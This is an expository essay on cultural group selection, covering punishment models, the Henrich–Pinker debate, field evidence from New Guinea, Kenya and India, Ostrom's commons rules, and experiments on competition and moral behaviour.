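*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) describes a model in which people who follow a norm punish those who break it and those who fail to punish. If the penalties are large enough, nobody gains by deviating, whether the norm helps the group, harms it or does neither.

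Using the numbers from the worked example, suppose a group requires a ritual that takes 1 unit from each member and benefits nobody. Everyone ends up with 9 units instead of 10. But anyone who skips the ritual loses 2 units as a fine and ends up with 8, so everyone keeps performing it. In a second group, the same fine enforces restraint. Everyone there ends up with 14 units, and a lone free-rider gets about 13. Both norms can last indefinitely, even though the second group does far better.

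Reputation has the same weakness, because a person who cares about it will follow the local rule, whatever it is. In a reply to critics of group selection, Henrich points out that communities attach good reputations to very different things, including food taboos. Tipping at least 10% in a restaurant is nearly obligatory in the United States but would seem strange in Japan.

Sanctions and reputation can therefore explain why a norm persists, but not why it helps the group. In this theory, competition between groups favours those with helpful norms. Because sanctions have already removed most of the disadvantage that individuals face within their group for following a norm, even slow competition between groups can decide which norms spread.

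Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary groups of early humans, one communicating by gesture and the other by speech. Members of each group do best by using its common method, so neither group is likely to switch by itself. But speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free. If this helps the speaking group grow faster, speech will eventually replace gesture without anyone having to make a sacrifice.

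Between-group competition rewards whatever helps a group outdo its rivals, even if it is cruel. Suppose a group requires its members to join raids, and each member gains 5 units from the raids but loses 1 through injuries. The members end up with 14 units each, the same as in the group that practises restraint. If the raids also leave the neighbours poorer, the raiding norm has a further competitive advantage. Parochial altruism can spread this way, since the raiders make sacrifices for one another while robbing outsiders.

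### Conquest, migration and imitation

Cultural group selection can work through conquest or extinction, selective migration, or imitation. These three processes differ greatly in speed, and each favours somewhat different norms.

In conquest, a group with an advantage in war takes its neighbours' land. The losing group ceases to exist, though its members may survive and join others. Henrich cites an estimate by Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, based on records from New Guinea, that a helpful norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a population this way. A group can also win without fighting if its norms help it raise more children. Early farmers probably replaced hunter-gatherers this way in many regions, but Henrich thinks the process takes thousands of years.

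Conquest favours military strength above all. From about 1820, the Nuer of southern Sudan took over much of the neighbouring Dinka's territory. The Nuer kinship system could bring together far more people over a wide area than the Dinka's. Such a system needs much cooperation among its members, but it was disastrous for the Dinka, whom the Nuer drove off, killed or absorbed.

Selective migration is less violent than conquest and, where people can move freely, much faster. People leave groups where life is bad and join groups where it is better. If 2% of a group's members leave each year and nobody replaces them, the group halves in about 35 years. But migration spreads a successful group's norms only if newcomers adopt them. If they keep their old habits, selective migration mixes the groups just as random migration does, and the most successful group receives the most free-riders.

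Norms can spread by imitation, without anyone moving, when people notice that a neighbouring group is doing well and copy what it does. Henrich estimates that a norm can spread this way within decades or centuries. He cites a 2002 model by Boyd and Richerson in which a helpful norm starts in a single group and spreads to groups that were stuck with worse ones. Imitation also lets a group combine ideas from several places, for example by taking its inheritance rules from one neighbour and its way of organising large building projects from another.

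However, imitators may copy the wrong people. The highest earner in group A is a free-rider with 14 units, and someone in group B who copies that person will adopt the free-riding that is slowly ruining A. Imitation spreads restraint much more reliably when nearly everyone in the successful group follows the norm and sanctions make breaking it unprofitable, because the highest earners then follow it too.

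Outsiders may also not know which norm made a group successful. They might copy a rich group's clothes or ceremonies and overlook its rules about debt. Henrich notes that people tend to copy many traits from successful individuals because it is often unclear which ones mattered. This makes imitation fast, but it also lets useless or harmful norms spread along with good ones.

### Is this really selection?

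The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, argues that the theory stretches the idea of natural selection until it explains nothing. In biology, genes copy themselves with random errors, and the errors that produce more copies accumulate over many generations. Pinker finds three differences when people apply this to groups:

- Success usually means wealth, power or territory, not a larger number of copies.
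- New norms aren't random, because leaders and reformers design them to solve problems.
- The successful group is usually the original one, not a distant descendant. The Roman Empire itself conquered the ancient world, and no population of little Roman empires competed to replace it.

Pinker concludes that group selection adds little to ordinary historical explanation. Historians already know that some societies have stronger armies or more stable governments and expand at their neighbours' expense.

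Henrich replies that models of cultural evolution don't need exact copies or random variation. Of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, 19 use continuously varying traits that people copy with errors. Other models in the field include learners who deliberately improve on what they copy. Henrich adds that the models contribute to the study of history because they predict what researchers should find. For example, the historian Peter Turchin has used them to predict when and where empires would emerge.

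Henrich has the better argument about the definition of selection. The worked example requires only that people leave unequal numbers of copies, whether or not someone invented the norm on purpose. But Pinker's Roman example raises a problem of evidence, because an empire may succeed through its norms, its geography or luck, and we can't tell which from a single case.

Pinker also challenges the idea that successful groups contain altruists. E. O. Wilson, a biologist who defended group selection, wrote that groups of altruists beat groups of selfish individuals. Pinker answers that organised groups win, often by coercing their members. The first complex states relied on slavery and savage punishments, and the national armies of recent centuries on conscription and brutal discipline. A conscript who advances because an officer will otherwise shoot him benefits the army, but not out of altruism.

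The theory relies heavily on sanctions, and people who behave well only to avoid a penalty are obedient, not ethically restrained. This objection damages the claim that competition selects for moral agents. Henrich argues that sanctions may later affect genetic evolution. People who readily learn and accept local norms suffer fewer penalties, so a real preference for following norms could spread over many generations. Even then, people would prefer to follow their own group's norms, including any that require them to mistreat outsiders.

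### Do we need group selection to explain cooperation?

Pinker thinks simpler processes can explain most human generosity. People help relatives, return favours and protect their reputations. They may be kind even to a stranger they will never meet again, because our ancestors could rarely be sure a meeting was the last.

Henrich accepts that these processes exist but doubts that they can support cooperation among thousands of strangers. Reciprocity becomes fragile in groups of more than about ten, because members who respond to a cheater by withdrawing their help also hurt everyone who cooperated. Reputation supports cooperation better, but it also becomes less effective as populations grow. In a 1998 simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

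The simulation shows a limit on what people can learn about one another, so reputation might work on a larger scale if they kept good records of one another's conduct or if information travelled more easily.

Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, dispute the argument about punishment. Many earlier models assume that punishers must punish every offence and that offenders never learn from punishment. In this paper's simulations, punishers may act only some of the time, and free-riders can start cooperating after a penalty. The simulated people also belong to several groups at once. Under these assumptions, punishers gain more than they lose often enough for punishment to evolve by individual selection, even in fairly large groups.

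If these assumptions are realistic, cooperation can begin without competition between groups, which would weaken the historical case for cultural group selection. The assumptions still wouldn't determine which norms people enforce, since individuals who benefit from punishing can enforce a useless norm as easily as a good one.

### A dispute about accounting

Some biologists accept the mathematics of group selection but prefer to use kin selection, which explains altruism by the benefits it brings to others who carry the same genes. West, Griffin and Gardner argue in *Social semantics* that kin selection models are easier to build and to apply to particular species. The central formula of kin selection is Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, which Hendrycks applied to AI agents.

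Hamilton's rule and the Price equation often give the same answer. In Henrich's general version of Hamilton's rule, *r* measures how strongly a person's own altruism predicts altruism in the rest of the group. Common descent is only one possible reason for the link. In the worked example, *r* is the between-group share of the variance. With *r* = 0.36, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, *rb* is 1.8, which exceeds *c*, so restraint spreads. With *r* = 0.01, *rb* is 0.05, so restraint declines. The Price equation gave the same results.

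Low relatedness by descent therefore doesn't rule out altruism. Strangers can have a high *r* if restrained people mostly deal with one another.

Henrich shows that even reciprocity can count as group selection. He considers three equally common kinds of pair: two players who return favours, two who always cheat, and one of each. The players who return favours use tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate first and then do whatever their partner did last. In a mixed pair, the cheat comes out ahead. But pairs who both use tit-for-tat earn more together in every round. After *m* rounds, the two effects are:

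*W* × Δ*P* = 0.167*m* − 0.33

Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if the partners meet more than twice, even though it never earns more than its partner. A biologist can reach the same conclusion without mentioning groups by averaging each player's earnings over all three kinds of pair.

West and colleagues open their original review with a remark by the biologist Alan Grafen that the two approaches involve "no disagreement about matters of substance". Birch and Okasha (2015) are more cautious and ask whether the theories are ultimately equivalent. For simple cases like the worked example, the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

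Henrich prefers to count by groups because people who think about only one group can easily miss the effects of competition between groups. He imagines an animal that has eaten all it wants and can either leave the rest of its food for another member of its group or let it rot. The animal gives up nothing by sharing, but in a population with a single group, selection favours letting the food rot, because feeding a rival lowers the animal's relative success. With several groups, selection can favour sharing, because groups that waste less food grow faster.

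### When restraint spreads and when it collapses

The models imply the following conditions, though some can compensate for others. For example, strong sanctions reduce the disadvantage of restraint relative to free-riding, so restraint can spread with smaller differences between groups.

1. Groups must differ enough in how much restraint their members show. Restraint spreads if the between-group share of the variance exceeds cost divided by benefit, and declines if the groups are too alike.
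2. Most of the benefit must stay within the group. If rivals benefit equally, the restrained group pays the cost and gains no advantage.
3. Newcomers must adopt the local norm. Restraint collapses if free-riders keep arriving and keep their old habits.
4. Members must be able to detect free-riding and make it unprofitable. Restraint is in danger when offences are easy to hide or the fine is smaller than the gain.
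5. Punishing must be cheap, or enough members must share the work. If a few people bear the whole cost, they will probably give up, and free-riding will return.
6. Competition between groups must work faster than restraint declines inside them. A group that would win in 500 years gains nothing if its own norm disappears in 50.
7. Imitators must copy the norm that made a group successful. Restraint loses ground if they copy the group's richest free-riders, or only the parts of its conduct that cost nothing.
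8. Restraint must help a group more than aggression does. Where raiding or deceiving outsiders pays better, competition between groups will spread those norms instead.
9. There must be enough groups for luck to average out. With only two or three, an accident can destroy the most restrained group, and its norm may disappear with it.

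## Evidence from human societies

These conditions come from models, so real groups may not meet them. Anthropologists have tried to measure some of them in the field, starting with how often groups die out.

### How often groups replace one another

The estimate that a norm needs centuries to spread by conquest comes from a 1995 study of clan warfare in New Guinea by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the share of clans that died out in each 25-year generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% across ethnic groups, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, where about 35% of men died from war, it was 18%.

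Even at high rates, clan extinction would take centuries to spread a norm. Suppose 10% of clans hold a norm that protects them completely. In each generation, 16.7% of the other clans die out, and surviving clans fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The norm then takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to reach 90% of clans. At the lowest extinction rate it would take about 6,800 years, and at the highest about 290. Real norms would spread more slowly, because none protects a clan completely and because refugees from a defeated clan, who typically joined relatives in other clans, may have kept their old norms.

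Turchin's main doubt concerns the scale of the fighting, because most wars were between clans that spoke the same language. More than 1,000 languages survive in New Guinea, which suggests that whole cultures seldom replaced one another. Turchin attributes this to the mountains and dense forest, and contrasts them with the Eurasian steppe, where single languages spread over thousands of kilometres. If the clans that fought each other had nearly the same norms, selection among them could have changed those norms only slightly, despite the high death rate among clans.

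### How much neighbours differ

Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath measured such differences in 2009 with the World Values Survey, a questionnaire on attitudes and beliefs. For pairs of neighbouring countries, they calculated what share of the variation in answers lay between the two countries. This is *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the between-group share in the variance rule. It was roughly ten times as large for culture as for genes. Competition between groups could therefore spread a norm that disadvantages the individuals who follow it, even if the norm's benefit is only about a tenth of what a gene for the same behaviour would need to bring.

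Modern countries have schools and police forces that make their citizens more alike, so they may be a poor guide to earlier societies. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, asked 759 Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana herders in northern Kenya about 49 norms. These groups compete for pasture and water and raid one another's livestock. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the variance rule to the study's figures and to the genetic figure it cites for comparison.

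| Groups compared | Share of variation between groups | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clans or territorial sections of one people | 0.2% to 5.8% | 17 to 500 |
| Different Kenyan peoples | 8.7% to 21.5% | 5 to 11 |
| Genes, neighbouring peoples in Congo | 0.2% at most | 500 or more |

A norm that requires a herder to give up one goat could therefore spread through competition between peoples if it brought the herder's people benefits worth a dozen goats. For the norm to spread through competition between clans, the benefits would usually have to be far larger. This supports Turchin's view that clan wars do little to spread norms that require individual sacrifice.

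The rule assumes that each additional cooperator brings the same benefit. *Why cultural distance can promote* (2024) treats this as the simplest case and finds that, more generally, cultural distance can also impede outcomes that benefit the group.

What people say about norms may also differ from what they do, so a survey of their beliefs can be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of the Mukogodo of Kenya. They say that parents should prefer sons, but they invest more in their daughters, who have better marriage prospects than sons because the Mukogodo are poorer than their neighbours.

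### Whether shared norms predict cooperation

Handley and Mathew also tested the theory's prediction that, if competition between groups shaped people's norms, people should feel more obliged to help strangers from culturally similar groups than strangers from dissimilar ones. They described 16 situations in which someone could help a stranger or avoid harming them, and varied the stranger's group. When the between-group share of cultural variation rose from 5% to 15%, the predicted probability that a respondent would endorse cooperating fell by nearly half.

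Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best. Turkana warriors enforce these norms by beating and fining comrades who behave like cowards on a raid. According to earlier work by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, an average raiding party has 315 men, most of them not close relatives. Turkana raiders admire men who steal animals from another people but strongly disapprove of men who steal from another Turkana territory, even when their own territory would share the spoils. They give up this gain for the sake of other Turkana and recognise no such duty to other peoples.

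The Kenyan groups that live further apart also differ more in their norms. The correlation is 0.93, so a statistical model can't reliably tell whether culture or distance explains the results. Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms correlate less with distance (0.63) and still predict cooperation best. This makes distance a less likely explanation, but cooperation could also cause cultural similarity, since people who help one another have more chances to learn one another's customs.

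The Rendille don't fit the pattern. They endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping another Rendille clan, although they have more in common with other Rendille. They are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have settled on this policy by deliberation.

### Culture or local conditions

In 2011 Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace argued that researchers had mistaken the effects of local conditions for those of culture. They studied 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, so culture was roughly constant. Villagers played a public goods game for money and made decisions about sharing salt, which is valuable there. Cooperation still differed between villages. Age and the size of a person's social network were associated with contributions of money, while village size and the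 number of adult sisters a person had living there were associated with decisions about salt.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, replied that the differences between villages were small. Only 4% of the variation in money contributions lay between Lamba and Mace's villages, compared with 12% between societies in the earlier cross-cultural project that Lamba and Mace had criticised. That project used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In the project's second phase, which used several bargaining games, 10% to 38% of the variation lay between sites and only 2% to 5% between communities at the same site. Henrich and colleagues added that Lamba and Mace tried dozens of variables, so some of the associations they found could be due to chance.

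One figure in the reply supports Lamba and Mace's case, though. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, 27% of the variation in a public goods game was between villages. Henrich and colleagues use this to argue that public goods games show larger group differences than ultimatum games, but it also means that villages with a common culture can differ a great deal.

Hunter-gatherer camps can differ even more. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports a sharing game with 290 people in 18 camps, where 43% of the variation in sharing was between camps. On average, people kept 27% of their rice in the most generous camp and all of it in the least generous. People shared more in camps whose membership changed less. Those who expect to keep the same neighbours have a selfish reason to share, whatever norms they learned as children.

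Differences in behaviour between camps don't help a norm to spread if people change their behaviour whenever they change camp. Selection requires variants to be inherited, and finding in a survey or a game that a large share of the variation in behaviour is between groups doesn't show that they are.

Henrich and colleagues fairly reply that norms can adapt to local conditions. A people that depends on irrigation may develop stricter rules about water than one that depends on rain. A link between environment and behaviour therefore doesn't rule out culture as a cause. To separate the effects of culture and environment, researchers would need to follow people who move, or groups whose environment changes.

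### Where the evidence is weakest

Smith accepts the core argument of a 2016 overview by Richerson and his co-authors, that some differences between groups are cultural, some cultural traits last, and some help groups succeed. Nation states, for example, have displaced smaller societies. Smith has doubts about the psychology that is supposed to keep competing groups different.

If conformity does this, people should adopt common behaviour even when it leaves them worse off, but Smith finds little evidence that they do so when cooperation is at stake. In experiments, people more often copy the highest earners, which can reduce cooperation. The punishment explanation predicts that people will punish anyone simply for breaking a norm, but Smith finds that they punish more selectively, mostly where they can expect better treatment or a better reputation in return.

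Norms also seem to change too quickly for conquest to explain. Related societies often inherit similar languages, but their food-sharing practices show little sign of common descent. Cooperation among foragers can change within a generation, while Soltis and his co-authors estimate that conquest takes centuries to spread a norm. Imitation and migration are faster, but Smith doubts that they explain how closely norms fit local conditions.

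Curry and his co-authors surveyed 60 societies and found that helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and being brave counted as good everywhere. If sanctions can stabilise any norm, ideas of what is moral should differ much more between societies. Smith takes this agreement as evidence that people shape norms to suit their interests, but concedes that groups with harmful norms may have died out before anyone could study them.

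Commentators on the 2016 overview disputed what should count as group selection. Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand titled their reply *Cultural evolution need not imply group selection*. When people copy a richer neighbour or move to a richer village, they may just be trying to do better for themselves. Smith thinks what counts as group selection depends on whether one counts copies of the norm or children. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, responds that biologists' accounting of genetic benefits has little bearing on most of the evidence Smith reviews. Copies of the norm matter more for the spread of restraint, since norms also spread by imitation.

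### Rules that rivals make for themselves

Smith favors the explanation that people notice when their group works badly and design better rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), involving fisheries, pastures, forests and water supplies shared by many people, any of whom could overuse them.

In the 1970s fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were overusing their fishing grounds and fighting over the best places. After about a decade of experimenting, they agreed on a rota. Each September the eligible fishers draw lots for named fishing spots, and every day each boat moves one spot along, so everyone gets a turn at the best ones. A fisher whose turn has come at a good spot will arrive early, notice any intruder, and have a selfish reason to enforce the rota. This largely solves the problem of who takes on the burden of punishing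 rule-breakers.

Ostrom compared communities whose rules had lasted, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. She found eight features, or design principles, that the lasting ones tended to share:

- Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
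- Monitors check on the users and the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups manage local matters within larger ones.

In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel adopted a simple, lasting rule that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count a family's cows, and the family's supply of hay limited its herd. By contrast, the fishers of Bodrum, in Turkey, included trawler crews, small-boat owners and part-timers. No group could keep newcomers out or make rules for the others, and the fishery declined.

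None of the failed cases Ostrom studied had more than three of the eight features. She chose the cases herself, which could have biased her findings, but later research mostly supports them. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies relevant to the features and found the features well supported. But communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier to set up monitoring and meetings, so the features could partly be a result of cooperation.

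Groundwater users in California faced a harder problem, because they included cities and companies that could each gain by pumping more. If they all did, seawater could enter the wells near the coast. In one basin, users signed an agreement to pump less, which took effect only once holders of most of the water rights had signed. This meant nobody had to cut back first while the others kept pumping. An official then measured and published how much each user took.

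These cases are only partly evidence for cultural group selection. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* counts an institution as evidence only if it spreads between groups at a different rate from its alternatives. Alanya's rota doesn't meet this requirement, since the village invented it without copying a more successful rival. The Californian rules come closer, because Smith reports that surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted them. According to the same Maine paper, visible practices, such as putting radio antennas on boats, can spread by imitation. Good bookkeeping, which outsiders can't see, may spread only if groups without it fail.

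Most of this restraint also benefits the people who practice it. A fisher who leaves a spot to its rightful user today has their own spot respected tomorrow. Such rules depend on boundaries, which usually work by keeping outsiders away.

### What war between groups selects for

In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a simulation of how parochial altruism might have evolved. The simulated people differ in two inherited traits. Altruists help their group even when doing so leaves them worse off, and egoists don't. Tolerant people gain from trade with other groups, while parochial people are hostile to outsiders and lose those gains. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight for their group.

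Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Tolerant altruists lose out by helping others but win no wars, and parochial egoists lose trade and don't fight. People with both traits do worst within their own group, since they lose trade and risk death in battle. But groups with many of them tend to win wars, and their descendants replace the losers. Over thousands of generations, the simulated populations had either many tolerant egoists and few wars or many parochial altruists and frequent wars most of the time.

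In this model, self-sacrifice and war become common together, while most people who live in peace with their neighbours are egoists who gain from trade. If the model is right, selection can produce self-sacrifice or good relations with outsiders, but seldom both in the same people.

The simulation shows what could have happened, and its results depend on small groups and frequent deadly wars. Direct evidence of warfare before farming is sparse. Theories of this kind also assume that conflict between groups was uniquely intense among humans, but *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* argues that humans and chimpanzees behave too similarly for that assumption to be safe. The model concerns genes, so it doesn't show how quickly learned hostility could spread or fade.

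Recent wars provide more direct evidence. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) brought together nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. People who had experienced more wartime violence tended to join more local groups, participate more in community affairs and behave more generously in experiments. The effect often lasted for years.

Some of these studies compared how people treated insiders and outsiders. In experiments after wars in Georgia and Sierra Leone, people who had experienced more of the conflict became more committed to sharing equally within their own group, but not with outsiders. The change appeared in people who were about seven to twenty years old during the war. Bauer and his co-authors consider the evidence of parochialism suggestive, because many of the studies did not measure how people treated former enemies.

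The results have other possible explanations. Armed groups may attack places that are already well organised, and the least cooperative residents may leave after a war. Several studies dealt with this by comparing people whose exposure to violence depended largely on chance. But even a real effect would mostly be a change within individuals, and it would count as selection only if the more cooperative groups then lasted longer or attracted more imitators.

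### Restraint between enemies

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro examined restraint towards outsiders in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) by comparing three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrict before the Second World War.

| Kind of warfare | Rule before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Detailed protocol of 1936, which Britain and Germany had both accepted | Germany abandoned it within months, and the United States did so on its first day at war with Japan |
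| Bombing of cities | Draft rules of 1923 that never took effect | Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until 1940, then escalated |
| Chemical weapons | Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the United States and Japan had not ratified | No major power in Europe used them on a large scale in battle |

Legro attributes this pattern to the culture of each military service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to win wars. German naval officers saw the submarine as a weapon against trade. The British air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland. Most armies regarded gas as a nuisance that slowed their own advance. Each service pushed for the weapons that suited its way of fighting, and this affected what political leaders thought possible. The strength of the written rules doesn't explain the pattern, because the most detailed set of rules collapsed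 first.

Three kinds of warfare in one war are a small sample for a general rule. Fear of retaliation could also explain much of the restraint in using gas. British leaders prepared to use gas against a German landing in 1940, so their restraint had limits. Moral objections to gas did not stop the Nazi regime from murdering millions of people with it in its camps.

How much people had to sacrifice to obey the rule seems to have mattered a great deal. Under the 1936 protocol, a submarine had to make sure that a merchant ship's crew was safe before sinking the ship. To do so, the submarine usually had to surface, where guns or aircraft could destroy it. An army that didn't use gas gave up much less. Fishers in Alanya also gave up little by following the rota, because everyone who left a good spot would soon have another turn at it.

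Clear breaches were easier to deter than doubtful ones. In Alanya, a boat in the wrong place is easy to see. A large gas attack would have been equally obvious. But bombers often missed their targets, so an accidental bombing could look deliberate. On 24 August 1940 German aircraft dropped bombs on London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night.

Restraint also depended on whether victims could respond. Fishers could confront an intruder, and Californian water users could take one another to court. Germany and Britain each had enough gas to retaliate if the other used it. Chinese troops could not retaliate with gas, and Japan used it against them repeatedly.

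## Experiments and company data on competition and moral behaviour

Wars and fisheries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much competition alone affected people's conduct. In a laboratory, researchers can make some people compete and compare them with others who don't. Many of these experiments use the public goods game.

### How people play with and without sanctions

People typically begin a public goods game by contributing a fair share of their money, then contribute less each round. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students play in groups of four, with new partners each round. By the sixth and last round, about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer of their 20 units. When players could pay 1 unit to fine another player 3, contributions rose, and about three-quarters contributed at least 15 units in the last round.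 One explanation for the decline without fines is that many people contribute only while others do, so a few free-riders gradually discourage the rest.

People may come to prefer a group that can fine them, even if they avoid it at first. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 players choose, before each of 30 rounds, between a group with sanctions and one without. Only about a third chose sanctions at first, but more than 90% did by the end. By then members of that group contributed nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen almost to zero. Most players who moved to the group with sanctions contributed more as soon as they arrived, so migration spread the norm of contributing.

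The players had a selfish reason to move to the group with sanctions, since it soon earned more. Their contributions also harmed nobody outside the group, so the experiment didn't test whether people would choose a group whose rules protected outsiders at the members' expense.

### Competition within groups and between them

Competition between groups can also stop the decline. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016), 168 students in Valencia played in groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the four-player game with *k* = 2. Before the first ten rounds, the students learned what would happen after those rounds.

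| What would happen after ten rounds | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| Groups would learn whether they were in the bottom third | 42% |
| The lowest-earning third of individuals would be out of the game | 36% |
| The lowest-earning third of groups would be out of the game | 92% |

Contributing raises a player's risk of exclusion when individuals compete to stay in, because a contributor always earns less than a free-rider in the same group. When groups compete, each contribution lowers the risk for the whole group. The threat was mild, since excluded players still received their usual 50 units each round.

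The remaining players then played ten more rounds with no further threat. In the groups that had survived the contest between groups, contributions fell from 85% to 28%, and by the last round they were no longer statistically different from those in the other versions. This counts against the idea that the survivors of competition will be moral, because the contest had removed the least cooperative groups and the rest still contributed much less once the threat was gone. Ten rounds may be too few for a habit of cooperation to form, but the threat seems to have mattered much more than which groups survived.

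Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness among Acquaintances*, compared competition within a class and between classes, using 25 classmates. One student sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the recipient chose how much to return. On average, recipients returned 39% without competition, 30% when the class's three highest earners would get double pay, and 37% when the class was competing with another. All the students went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice or boredom could explain part of the difference.

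Competition between groups raised players' average earnings in the experiment reported in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*. This is an advantage over punishment, because in many punishment experiments the fines and the cost of imposing them exceed the gains from the extra cooperation.

### Do workers in competitive industries trust people more?

A company resembles a group in a public goods game. Employees can help colleagues or leave the work to them, and a company full of free-riders may lose business to its rivals. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele therefore predicted in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018) that stronger competition between firms would make workers more cooperative. They measured cooperativeness with a standard survey question on whether most people can be trusted, because the answers partly reflect how trustworthy the respondents themselves are.

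The first analysis covered 614 American workers and measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that did not go to its 50 largest firms. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 points more likely to trust people. The share was 87% among used-car dealers and about 1% among firms that make chocolate from cacao beans. The result implies that a worker at a used-car dealer would be about 16 points more likely to trust people than an otherwise similar worker at one of those chocolate makers.

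Trusting people might prefer competitive industries, so the economists also looked at changes over time. Starting in the 1970s, American states let in banks from other states, at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust barely changed for three years after a state's reform, then began to rise. The estimated effect averaged 1.6 points a year. Henrich, in ProSocial World's *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (2021), puts the total at over 12 points after about a decade. However, easier credit could have affected trust in ways unrelated to people's workplaces.

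One study used German surveys from 2003, 2008 and 2013 to follow individual workers. Workers tended to become more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one. The study measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 1/3 for an industry of three equal firms and 1/4 for an industry of four. The estimated effect is 0.45 times the fall in the index, so a move from the first industry to the second would raise the chance of trusting people by nearly 4 percentage points. Workers whose trust had already risen were no more likely to move to competitive industries, which makes it less likely that trust caused the moves.

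Francois and colleagues ran an experiment in Paris to test the mechanism. Pairs of players each had €10 and could contribute to a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. In the competitive version, a pair received its pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. Everyone got new partners and rivals in each of 19 rounds.

Suppose all four players contribute €10 and each receives €15. A player who instead keeps €1 ends with €15.25 in the ordinary game. In the competitive game, that player's pair trails by €1 and loses its pot, leaving the player with only the €1. The typical contribution fell from about €2 to below €1 in the ordinary game but rose from below €5 to over €6 in the competitive game. Afterwards, 67% of players in the competitive game said people could be trusted, compared with 51% in the ordinary game.

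Generous rivals raised a player's trust as much as generous partners did, even though the rivals' generosity made the player more likely to lose. Players therefore seem to have learned something about people in general, rather than just being pleased to have earned more. This is a hopeful sign that cooperation learned in one group can improve people's view of outsiders.

But people can trust others without showing restraint towards them. A sales team whose members trust one another may still deceive its customers. In the Paris game, contributing was often the most profitable choice if others contributed, so it doesn't count as ethical restraint. The surveys support the claim that competition between firms changes what workers learn, but they don't show that it selects cooperative firms, because they don't record whether the firms that closed had less cooperative staff than those that survived.

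### Markets that harm someone else

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, measured harm to a third party directly. Participants who decided alone could either take €10 or save the life of a mouse, and 46% took the money. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have been killed. In the market condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In this condition, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

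But the people who decided alone decided only once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of bargaining and repetition. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves, but if they took any money, the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

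| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No bargaining | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result, but the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was held constant. Part of the effect of repetition arises because both studies classified people as willing if they lapsed even once in ten rounds. If people are classified by their median price instead, both ten-round figures are about 57%.

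Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2016) found in *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* that prices depended mainly on the numbers of buyers and sellers, whether or not trading did harm. People with moral objections traded less. The falling prices in the mouse experiment therefore may not mean that traders cared less about the mice.

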